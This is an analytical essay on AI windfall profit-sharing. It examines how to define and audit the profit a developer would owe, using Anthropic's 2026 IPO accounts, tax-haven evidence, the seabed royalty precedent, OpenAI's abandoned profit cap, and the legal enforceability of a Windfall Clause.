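Paying the public's share in stock could harm competition more than safety. A fund that owned half of each of today's leading developers would lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers, so the government would have a reason to favour them. Holding the same percentage of every new entrant would reduce the problem, but the law would have to extend the levy to small companies.

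One answer is to make the shares passive. When the US government acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's board. Such an agreement limits political interference in the business but doesn't change the government's financial interest. It would also disappoint anyone who wants the public to own half of an AI company in order to influence how the company develops AI.

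Moving the shares to a private body doesn't remove the conflict either. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put its mission ahead of profit, but most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. A safety decision that halved the share price would have cost it about $65 billion at the original valuation. A Windfall Clause paid in cash would give its recipients a similar interest in profit, since a rule that reduced profit in the 20% bracket would cost them 20 cents of each dollar lost.

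The holder can depend less on one company by gradually selling shares and buying a broad mix of investments. If it sold a tenth of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 35% of them left after ten years. But it would give up any later windfall on the shares it sold. A fund that also held low-ranking shares of the kind O'Keefe preferred could sell its ordinary stock and still receive a large payment after a breakthrough.

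## Can outsiders check what a firm owes?

Outsiders can easily check who owns a block of stock by looking at the share register, but a schedule that takes part of each year's profit depends on someone measuring that profit correctly. One way to test such a schedule's transparency is to have two honest auditors work separately from the same papers to calculate the amount owed. If their answers differ, the contract is ambiguous, and a firm can use that ambiguity to pay less.

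### One company, seven measures of profit

Anthropic's share offering in 2026 gave outsiders their first detailed look at the accounts of an independent AI developer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* summarizes the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Its operating loss, which covers only the cost of running the business, was $693 million. It also reported an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out non-cash costs such as pay in stock. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the business brought in $3.93 billion in cash, or about $3.45 billion after capital spending.

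The table applies a flat 10% share to each measure and assumes that a firm with a loss owes nothing. The 2020 brackets would collect nothing on any of these measures, because they begin at 0.1% of GWP, or $118.2 billion in 2025.

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result | Owed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80,748 million | Nothing |
| Net result without the revaluation of notes | −$8,360 million | Nothing |
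| Operating result | −$693 million | Nothing |
| Adjusted operating income | $1,618 million | $162 million |
| Adjusted net income | $2,671 million | $267 million |
| Cash from operations, after capital spending | $3,450 million | $345 million |
| Cash from operations | $3,930 million | $393 million |

Both auditors could accept every figure in the middle column and still disagree by $393 million if the contract did not define "profit."

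Most of the net loss came from an accounting charge of $72.4 billion. Anthropic had borrowed from investors such as Amazon and Google through convertible notes, which are debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the notes gained value as the company did, and because they are debt, the company recorded the increase as a loss. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of a company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the note is worth $10 billion and the company records a $9 billion loss without spending anything.

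A schedule based on net profit would therefore collect least when a firm's prospects improved most. In the second quarter, Anthropic had its first operating profit, $974 million, but a net loss of $66.3 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If the company's value had fallen, the notes would have lost value and the company would have recorded a gain, so it might have owed money in a bad year. The charge reflects a real transfer from shareholders to noteholders, but that transfer cost the business nothing, so a profit-sharing contract should leave it out.

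The adjusted figures avoid this problem but give management more discretion. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relayed a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted operating margin for the third quarter. The amended filing a few days later put it at 15%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. On revenue of about $17 billion, the difference is roughly $600 million of profit. US rules require a company to show how it got from the standard measure to the adjusted one, so an auditor can trace each step, but the company decides which costs to leave out. Excluding stock pay is doubtful, since a company that paid its staff entirely in shares would appear to have no wage costs.

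Cash flow is harder to embellish, but it depends on when money moves. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the half-year because it rents most of its computing, though Tully reports that the company has begun to buy some chips. If it had bought $10 billion of chips in those six months and all else had been equal, its cash flow after capital spending would have been about −$6.5 billion. Cash flow also includes interest, and Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on investors' money in the half-year.

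Operating profit is the best starting point of the seven, but it needs its own rules, including one for the period it covers. Anthropic had a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and an operating profit in the second, so a 10% share would have collected $97 million if settled quarterly and nothing if settled every six months.

The contract also has to say whether gifts the firm chooses to make reduce the share it has promised to pay. Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion and would have owed $143 million.

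How a contract treats past losses could matter more than either. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that $113.2 billion of the company's $132.9 billion deficit came from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments. If a contract let the firm set all its past losses against future profit, the firm would owe nothing on its first $132.9 billion of profit. If the contract excluded the revaluations, that figure would fall to $19.7 billion. At a 10% rate, the choice would change what the firm owes by $11.3 billion.

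### Separating AI profit from other profit

Anthropic sells little except AI, but a conglomerate such as Alphabet also sells advertising, and AI increasingly determines which advertisements people see. Nobody can say objectively how much of the resulting profit AI produced. US companies must publish results for each business segment, but management defines the segments. Alphabet publishes no figure for AI profit. It reports on Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures, and it has kept the cost of developing its general AI models in a separate corporate category.

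Even if the parties agreed on which division counted as AI, they would need a price for what that division bought from the rest of the group. Suppose an AI division earns $100 billion in revenue, spends $20 billion on staff and other costs, and uses computing that costs the group's cloud division $40 billion to provide.

| Price the cloud division charges | AI division's profit | Cloud division's profit | Group's profit |
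|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $35 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| $70 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |

A 10% share of the AI division's profit would be $3.5 billion at the lower price and $1 billion at the higher one. Using the price an unrelated customer would pay may not determine how much the firm owes, because there can be several such prices. Anthropic, for example, bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and says this computing cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts.

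The Windfall Clause of 2020 avoids the question by counting the profit of the whole group, and the last column of the table shows why this works. But it also counts profit unrelated to AI. A compromise is to charge only growth in profit, as the European Union did with its 2022 levy on fossil fuel companies, which applied to profit more than 20% above the average since 2018. An auditor needs only past accounts to calculate the excess. However, the method treats all growth as windfall, and a young developer that has only made losses has no meaningful average.

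Investments in other AI companies also need a rule. At Anthropic's offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Depending on how a group accounts for such a stake, a 10% rise in the price could add $10 billion to its pre-tax profit even if it sold no shares. The 2020 definition, pre-tax profit, would count that gain, while operating profit would exclude it.

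### Profit booked in tax havens

A schedule written into national law may reach only the profit that a company declares in that country. Evidence from oil, gas and mining suggests that windfall profits are the most likely to be declared elsewhere. *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Tax Observatory, describes a study of 77 multinationals across 206 countries. The researchers combined financial and extraction data to track how profits in different kinds of subsidiary changed with the price of the main commodity each group extracted. Price rises are a reasonable way to identify windfalls because world prices are largely outside any one company's control.

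On average, the groups declared about 12 cents of each dollar of profit, and about 20 cents of each dollar of windfall, in tax havens. Subsidiaries in havens paid an effective tax rate of 6.18%, against 33% in the countries where the groups extracted their products. These subsidiaries had few of the groups' assets or employees and tended to specialise in insurance or in lending within the group.

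If a government plans a levy assuming that $88 of every $100 of windfall will appear outside tax havens, it will find only $80 there, and its forecast will be 10% too high even if it predicts total profit exactly. France expected its 2022 levy to raise about €200 million but collected €69 million, while Spain, which based its levy on turnover, raised about €1.1 billion. These results are weaker evidence than the study because the levies differed in more than their base, and profit shifting may explain only part of the French shortfall.

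The study also can't establish that the companies moved every extra dollar to avoid tax, because a trading subsidiary in a haven might really earn more when prices jump. The figure could well be higher for AI, since a developer can assign the rights to a model to a subsidiary in another country and have the rest of the group pay to use the model.

Chiocchetti and colleagues recommend starting from a group's consolidated accounts, which combine the parent and the companies it controls as if they were one business. Payments between subsidiaries then cancel out, so the group gains nothing by choosing their prices. A national tax still requires dividing the total between countries, for example by sales. A worldwide contract with one recipient doesn't need that step, so it is easier to audit.

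The global minimum tax, which about 140 countries agreed on in 2021, provides a tested method. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15% in each country where they operate. The calculation starts from each subsidiary's profit as recorded for the group's consolidated accounts, before transactions within the group are cancelled out. It then applies a fixed list of adjustments, such as removing most dividends and adding back fines and bribes. At the 6.18% rate in the extractive study, the tax would add at most 8.8 cents per dollar of haven profit, and an allowance for local staff and equipment would reduce that amount.

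In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from two of the main charges, so the tax will collect little from most leading AI companies. Its accounting rules are still useful for a profit-sharing contract. One lets a group ignore changes in the market value of its assets and debts until it sells or settles them. The contract should make a rule like this compulsory, and should permanently exclude any loss on notes that convert into the firm's own shares.

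Consolidated accounts don't fully capture the profit of companies the parent doesn't control. A parent includes all the profit of a company it controls, but only its own share if it has a large minority stake, and possibly only dividends and changes in value if the stake is small. A signatory could reduce its reported profit by putting its best model into a joint venture and keeping 49%. The contract should list such ventures and count the firm's share of their profit.

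### Are simpler bases better?

Payments could be based on revenue, stock market value or the amount of computing a firm uses instead of profit. Each avoids some disputes about costs but adds a different distortion.

| Base | What an auditor must check | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales, and whether the firm records them before or after commissions | Firms with thin margins or losses pay as much as very profitable ones |
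| Stock market value | Share price and number of shares | The firm pays for profits that investors expect but may never arrive |
| Computing used | Chips, hours and suppliers' bills | Research costs more, whether or not it earns anything |
| Consolidated operating profit | All costs, plus a list of adjustments | Firms have a reason to inflate costs |

A 1% share of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been $163 million, almost the same as 10% of its adjusted operating income. An auditor could have confirmed the revenue much faster than the adjusted income. But the company would have owed the $163 million while running an operating loss.

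Revenue also depends on how a firm records its sales. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic apparently records some sales through cloud platforms at the full price, while OpenAI records certain cloud sales after deducting the platform's share. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, one company has $100 of revenue and the other has $80. Their profit is the same, but the first company would owe 25% more under a 1% share of revenue.

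Chiocchetti and colleagues offer market value as their other remedy because it is public for a listed company and much harder to manipulate than profit. A levy based on it would still need to specify which shares count. Anthropic's offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including all the shares it has promised. A 0.1% levy would come to $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion.

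The levy also depends on the day the shares are valued. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. With the larger share count, the levy would be about $2.0 billion at the opening price and $1.8 billion at the closing price. Using an average price over several months would fix this. An unlisted company has no daily price, and its valuation changes only when it sells shares, at a time it chooses.

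A levy on computing is the furthest from profit. Suppliers' bills are good evidence because buyer and seller have opposing interests, unless they belong to the same group. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But spending is a poor guide to how much computing a firm buys. About half of the $9.9 billion for the third quarter went on the short-term commitments. If that computing cost twice as much per unit as the rest, a levy on spending would charge about a third more than a levy on the quantity valued at normal prices.

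Measuring the quantity of computing directly requires converting between different chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. The conversion table would need an update with every new generation. A firm that learned to do the same work with half the computing would also halve its payment while its profit rose, so the base could shrink during the kind of breakthrough that a schedule is supposed to catch.

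### The seabed precedent

Diplomats argued over the same choice for minerals on the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. Each company mining under contract could choose to pay the Authority either a royalty, meaning a percentage of the metal's value, or a smaller royalty plus a share of profit.

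The royalty was 5% for the first ten years of production and 12% afterwards. Under the combined system, the royalty began at 2%. Until a company had recovered its investment, it also paid 35% of its mining profit up to a 10% annual return, 42.5% of the profit between 10% and 20%, and 50% above that. After recovery, these profit shares rose to between 40% and 70%.

A company might mine seabed ore, ship it and refine it, but only the mining drew on the common heritage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea dealt with this conglomerate problem by attributing profit to mining in proportion to mining's share of the company's investment. It attributed at least 25% of profit to mining if the company did all three and mainly produced cobalt, copper and nickel.

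Suppose a company produces $1 billion worth of metal a year, makes $400 million in profit and has invested $2.5 billion. The table shows what it would owe in an early year.

| The company's accounts | Royalty only | Royalty and profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining is 40% of the investment | $50 million | $80.5 million |
| Mining is 25% of the investment | $50 million | $57.8 million |
| The company makes no profit | $50 million | $20 million |

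The company would save $22.7 million under the combined system by moving some equipment from the mining column to the refining column, but it would save nothing under the royalty. An auditor for the Authority would have to inspect ships and refineries to contest the move. The Authority could calculate the royalty from tonnages and metal prices alone, but the company would owe $50 million even in a year without profit.

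In 1994, before anyone had mined commercially under these terms, governments replaced them. The new agreement required a simple system that avoided major administrative costs and gave the Authority adequate means of checking compliance. It suggested either a royalty or a royalty combined with a profit share. The Authority's later draft regulations centred on a royalty, but delegates kept arguing about whether to add a profit-linked charge, partly because miners on land also pay corporate tax.

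The case for a royalty is weaker for an AI windfall. The Authority is a small body that would have to check specialised projects, often run by private companies that publish little information. A windfall schedule would apply to a handful of very large groups that already have audited accounts. If the firm in the 2060 example owes $488 billion, spending $100 million a year on checking would take about 0.02% of the payment. Simplicity matters more below the windfall threshold, where NVIDIA would pay a few hundred million dollars. Above or below the threshold, the auditor could also use revenue as a warning sign and investigate, for example, a signatory whose sales doubled while its profit stayed flat.

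### A procedure for checking

The parties can try out the auditors' test before signing by giving two accounting firms the draft contract and a past year's accounts for several AI companies, then comparing the results. Where the results differed by more than, say, 1%, the parties would rewrite the definition. Once the contract was in force, checking would take five steps.

1. **Reference accounts.** The firm calculates operating profit from the annual consolidated accounts of its top company, under a named accounting standard. The contract includes a closed list of adjustments, covering the firm's own donations, stakes in other companies and any other item that the trial exposed. Anthropic's quarterly figures are unaudited, so the firm would make a provisional payment during the year and settle once its auditor had signed the annual accounts.
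2. **An independent auditor.** The fund, not the firm's managers, appoints a second accounting firm to check the calculation. The signatory pays the fee, and the fund changes the auditor every few years.
3. **A published calculation.** The firm publishes each figure on a single page. For NVIDIA's last full year, the page would show its pre-tax profit, GWP and the resulting $233 million, and anyone could repeat the sum.
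4. **Access to records.** The auditor may inspect contracts with related companies, the ownership of joint ventures and the internal prices behind any figure in the calculation. It keeps trade secrets confidential but reports the total effect of each adjustment. The right should last for several years after each payment, because some problems come to light late.
5. **A dispute body.** An independent accountant decides questions of arithmetic and accounting within a fixed period, such as 60 days, and arbitrators decide what the contract means. The firm pays the undisputed amount in the meantime and owes interest if it loses. The Convention on the Law of the Sea similarly let either side take a dispute over financial terms to binding commercial arbitration.

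These steps should apply whether or not the firm has listed its shares. Anthropic published its full accounts only because it wanted to sell stock, and even then some figures came late. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. The company filled it in a week later, with a total of $895.4 billion. A private developer has no filing deadline, so the contract would have to set one.

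Publishing the contract matters as much as publishing the calculation. Governments that follow the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) standard must disclose their contracts with oil and mining companies, including amendments. EITI's *Beyond the fine print* (2024) argues that citizens can then judge how much revenue a project brings in and model its future revenue. A side letter that redefined operating profit could cut an AI firm's payment without changing any rate, and outsiders would see the change only if the disclosure rule covered amendments.

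### What a fund in an LLC need not disclose

If a firm pays into a fund that it controls, outsiders need to check what the fund does with the money as well as whether the firm paid. A private foundation in the United States must file a public annual return that lists its investments, its grants and their recipients, and what it pays its officers. An LLC files no such public return and faces weaker transparency requirements overall, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report.

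An LLC could therefore keep private whom it supports, how much it pays them and why it chose them, along with its staff's salaries and the price at which it sold its shares. Anthropic's fund is an LLC, but Anthropic itself is a listed company and must tell investors about anything large enough to affect them. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* could take the exact number of shares in the fund from the prospectus. That duty protects people deciding whether to buy the stock. A $20 million grant to an organisation close to the company's management would be far too small to interest them, so the company might never have to mention it.

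A contract can require a fund set up as an LLC to publish the same annual return as a foundation and to have an outside auditor check it, without changing the fund's legal form. The fund could withhold the names of people who received direct payments and still publish how many it paid, how much they received and how it chose them.

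## Can a firm change the terms or refuse to pay?

Even after an auditor works out what a firm owes, someone has to make the firm pay. The contract may also have to last for decades, through changes its drafters could not foresee, such as a new tax on the same profit. The parties therefore need a way to correct the terms that does not let the firm escape its obligations when the payments become large.

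A change to the terms can be a correction, which leaves the public with roughly what the parties first intended, or an escape, which moves money from the public to shareholders. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a firm that wants to pay less can nearly always point to something that has changed.

### How OpenAI revised its profit cap

OpenAI's limit on investors' returns is the best-documented case of a company revising its own schedule. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would raise money through a new business, OpenAI LP, whose first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the business. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested that July but was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019).

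Under OpenAI's 2019 terms, only board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the company warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

Later caps were lower, but OpenAI reportedly planned to let them grow. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that gathers the public evidence, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

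Raising the cap by 20% a year would have made it much less restrictive. An investor who earned 11% a year would reach a fixed cap of eight times the investment after 20 years. If the cap grew by a compound 20% a year, it would be about 307 times the investment by then, and only an investor who had earned 33% a year would reach it.

By December 2024, OpenAI wanted a simpler structure. Fortune (2024) reported that the cap might have put off some investors, although OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round in history. Investors in that round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert its business within two years. The cap had given investors something to bargain over, even though it had not stopped OpenAI from raising money.

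OpenAI first planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) reports that Delaware's attorney general, who supervises charities registered there, implied that she had played a part in the reversal. OpenAI still intended to replace its capped profit shares with ordinary stock. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

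That argument is only partly convincing. The cap costs investors money only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, which is the case it was written for. If competition keeps every company's profit modest, no investor reaches the cap. Altman's better argument is that rivals without a cap can offer investors more.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit the 26% stake and the warrant instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports doubts about whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. Investors reportedly pushed to remove the caps, and Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* infers that they expected the company to become valuable enough to reach them.

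Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what the nonprofit gave up, because the company never published the total of its caps. Suppose investors and employees could together have received at most $1 trillion. The table ignores the warrant and any later share issues.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
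| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the caps had totalled $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received the same amount under both arrangements at a total value of about $4 trillion. Either way, it gained in the ordinary outcomes and lost in the windfall. That trade reverses the purpose of a windfall schedule, though a prudent charity might accept it, since a 26% stake has value today and the charity might never have received anything under the caps.

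The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have blocked the deal. Delaware's conditions concerned control and safety, and none of them restored the cap. The nonprofit had to keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, those directors had to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and OpenAI had to give the attorney general advance notice of major changes in governance.

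OpenAI did not have to break a contract to remove the cap, because the investors wanted it gone and the nonprofit's board, the other party to the bargain, agreed. The public had no vote, and its only protection was the board and two state officials. *Obsolete* doubts that the board would stand up to Altman after it dismissed him in November 2023 and quickly took him back. The 2019 rule excluded directors with a financial stake from such votes, but a director can depend on a chief executive in other ways.

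Commercial partners also renegotiate. OpenAI had promised Microsoft a share of its revenue, and in 2026 the two agreed to cap the total at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026). Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that this could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. On those figures, Microsoft gave up about 72% of what it might have received. But Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, so it benefits when OpenAI becomes more attractive to investors. A public fund that held only a claim on profit would get nothing in return for a similar concession.

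### Is the promise lawful in the first place?

A firm could also try to get out of the agreement by arguing that its directors had no power to sign it. Directors have fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of those duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in a 2020 report that directors would not breach their duties to shareholders by signing the Windfall Clause. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, expressly lets corporations give to charity. Under the business judgment rule, its courts do not second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith. The courts ask whether the decision was reasonable when the directors made it. The report therefore compares the Clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Zuckerberg,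 because in both cases the eventual cost was unknown when the company made the commitment.

The size of a gift also matters. In 1969 a Delaware court upheld a corporate donation, using the tax limit on deductible gifts as a guide to what was reasonable. The firm in the 2060 example would give away 9.8% of its profit, just inside the present tax limit of 10%, but a firm with twice the profit would give away 14.9%. If a court judged each payment as a new gift, the larger ones could be open to challenge. If it judged the original promise instead, later payments would be debts, and a company does not breach its duty to shareholders by paying its debts.

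The comparison with stock options has a weakness, because Facebook received Zuckerberg's work in return for the options, while a signatory receives goodwill and similar benefits, which are harder to value. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its public-service culture. Directors who sign a Clause should therefore record how they expect it to benefit shareholders.

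They should also sign while a windfall is still improbable and the expected cost is small. A shareholder vote strengthens the promise further.

OpenAI and Anthropic can defend a generous promise more easily because they are now public benefit corporations. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty does not give the public a way to enforce a promise, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price on 23 November, $2 million would have bought about 22,800 shares.

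### When breaking the contract costs less than keeping it

A party to a lawful contract can sometimes do better by breaking it and paying whatever a court awards, which lawyers and economists call an efficient breach. Suppose the firm in the 2060 example refuses to pay its $488 billion, expects a 70% chance of losing in court and spends $10 billion on the case. If the court can only order it to pay the original sum, its expected cost is about $352 billion, so refusing saves an expected $136 billion. Refusing would be worthwhile unless the firm was at least 98% sure of losing.

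Several features of English law could worsen the fund's odds in court. The usual remedy for breach is damages that put the injured party where performance would have put it. That party can recover only losses that both sides could have expected as a likely result of a breach, and a court awards nothing for a lost chance it considers "remote speculation".

This matters most if the firm breaks the contract before the windfall arrives. If the fund's claim would be worth $1 trillion after a breakthrough, a judge who thinks the chance of one is 1% would award $10 billion. If the firm's own researchers put the chance at 50%, the firm would have paid $10 billion to escape a liability worth $500 billion by their estimate. The fund would struggle to prove the judge wrong because the firm holds the best evidence.

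A court can instead order the firm to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English judges have discretion over this remedy and usually refuse it when money would be adequate compensation. They also refuse it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, as with a pure donation, even if the promise is in a formal deed.

The objection is much weaker once the windfall has arrived. The fund would be claiming a sum due under the contract, calculated from audited profit and a published estimate of GWP. English law treats this as a debt, so the fund would not have to prove its loss or persuade a judge that AI might transform the economy. A formal deed is enough for such a claim, even if the firm received nothing in return. If the firm announced early that it would not pay, the fund could generally keep the contract in force and sue when the money fell due.

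The serious gap is that a firm can sell a business before the windfall arrives. Suppose managers think one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while the market thinks the chance is tiny. The firm sells the division to an outside company that has not signed a profit-sharing agreement, takes payment in that company's shares and distributes them to its own shareholders. If the division then produces a windfall, neither company has to share it. A court will disregard a sham buyer that the firm created to avoid its obligations, but it will not normally take the business back from a buyer who acted in good faith. Under English insolvency law, courts can reverse some sales intended to defeat creditors, but only if the price was significantly too low. Here, a price based on the market's estimate might look fair to everyone except the managers.

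Lawyers could close part of this gap in advance:

- **An exchange of promises:** the fund could pay a fee or take on duties of its own, so that the Clause is not a pure gift.
- **An agreed valuation:** a panel of experts, chosen beforehand, could decide what an early breach had cost the fund. The firm would have reason to nominate sceptics, and experts disagree widely about AI.
- **An agreed premise:** both sides could state that they do not regard a windfall as remote speculation, so that the firm could not argue otherwise later.
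- **A registered charge:** the fund could hold a security interest in the AI business, like a bank's mortgage on a house, which would normally stay attached after a sale.

A court might not enforce the agreed premise. English courts strike out penalties, which they define as terms that impose a burden out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. A judge might see a clause as a penalty if it led to billions in damages for an event that had not happened. The same rule limits surcharges, and the contract would need to add about 40%, or $195 billion, to the unpaid bill to deter the firm with a 70% chance of losing.

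A legislature has more freedom to set penalties. US tax law adds a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax in some cases and 75% in cases of civil fraud. In the same example, refusing to pay would still be slightly cheaper than paying if the penalty were 20%, but not if it were 75%.

### Who would sue?

A remedy is useful only if somebody has the legal right, the money and the motive to ask for it.

| Possible claimant | What it has at stake in the 2060 example | Main weakness |
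|---|---|---|
| Each member of the public | About $49 a year | A lawsuit costs far more |
| A single independent trust | $488 billion a year | The firm may influence the choice of trustees |
| An attorney general | A duty to protect charitable assets | Politics, and no power over a promise to a non-charity |
| Other signatories | A rival with $488 billion more to spend | They may prefer to release one another |

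English law lets a contract give rights to outsiders whom it identifies by name or description, so a Clause could in theory allow everyone alive to sue, though almost nobody would. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended having few recipients, possibly just one, so that each has a strong reason to enforce the promise.

Jan Leike, an AI researcher who later helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman systems, doubted in 2020 that any recipient could win against a signatory trying to escape the Clause. He imagined a signatory that earns $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion of it on escaping. The drafters must write the Clause before the windfall, perhaps with $10 million, so a future company, possibly under different managers, could outspend them by a million to one.

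Leike looked at the McLibel case, in which McDonald's sued two people over leaflets that criticised the company. The defendants spent about £30,000 over ten years and McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether courts would work under a much greater imbalance.

The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's ceiling of $1 trillion, above which the firm gives away all further profit. Under the 2020 brackets, a firm with $11 trillion of profit in the 2060 economy would owe $1.7 trillion, so it could not gain by spending more than that to avoid paying. The ratio is still about 170,000 to one.

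But money has diminishing returns in court. Once both sides have excellent lawyers and all the documents, another billion dollars is unlikely to change what a clear contract means. Leike also compares the firm's spending in the dispute with the fund's spending on the draft. By the time of the dispute, the fund will own a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can borrow against it. Governments will also be richer, and some will want the firm to pay. The imbalance is most dangerous during drafting, when the firm can insert an ambiguous definition at no cost and the fund has little money to spend on finding it.

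In reply to Leike, O'Keefe proposed borrowing more from lending contracts. The firm would pay the legal fees of anyone who successfully enforced the Clause, and would promise to keep proper accounts and not to move its legal home. O'Keefe thought it best to turn the obligation into a security, like a bond, because courts have long experience of enforcing those. Holders of Argentina's growth-linked securities had a motive to fight for years and won, but they are still trying to collect most of the money.

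### Pledges that the giver can take back

These legal questions don't arise for the Anthropic founders' pledges, because nobody can enforce them. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their personal shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, and they generally cannot sell their shares for up to a year after the offering.

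The pledges are larger than the company's fund, which was worth $70 billion at the same price, so the larger commitment depends entirely on seven people not changing their minds. American courts have sometimes enforced a charitable pledge when the charity had relied on it, but the word "revocable" makes enforcement much harder.

The founders have decent reasons to keep some freedom. They may learn more about which causes work, or one of them may face a divorce or a large tax bill. But they could bind themselves to an amount while leaving the recipients open. With a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, the donor gives up the shares permanently and recommends recipients later. Canelakes notes that such funds have no annual payout requirement, so recipients can still wait a long time for the money even after a firm commitment to give.

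A company could make the same separation in a profit-sharing schedule by fixing the amount in advance and having trustees choose the recipients when the money arrives.

### Devices that are harder to undo

The most reliable method is to hand over shares before the windfall. The fund then owns its stake, and the firm would have to take it away rather than simply not pay. If the firm promised the shares but did not deliver them, an English court would be more willing to order delivery, because it regards some shares as unique. This is a reason to use the low-ranking class of stock that O'Keefe came to prefer. Its holders would need a right to veto any sale of the AI business or to receive matching shares in the buyer, since they would otherwise get nothing from an early sale at a low price.

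A company can also write the terms into its charter, the founding document that binds every later shareholder and board. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on any charter amendment that would damage its rights. If the fund held its own class of shares, ordinary shareholders could not remove the schedule by outvoting the fund.

Anthropic has used its charter to protect control of the company, but not to protect a profit-sharing schedule. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that, under the charter in force before the public offering, converting the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. However, the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.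 Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The charter thus protects the trust well against outside investors but less well against the people who run the company.

Timing matters for charters as well as contracts. The first confidential draft of Anthropic's filing gave the founders no special share, and a later draft added it, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Investors who bought in the offering knew about it and could pay less if they disliked it. By contrast, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are in court because they tried to add such control seven years after the company listed. OpenAI plans to list next year, so it can still write a binding schedule into its charter before public investors buy in.

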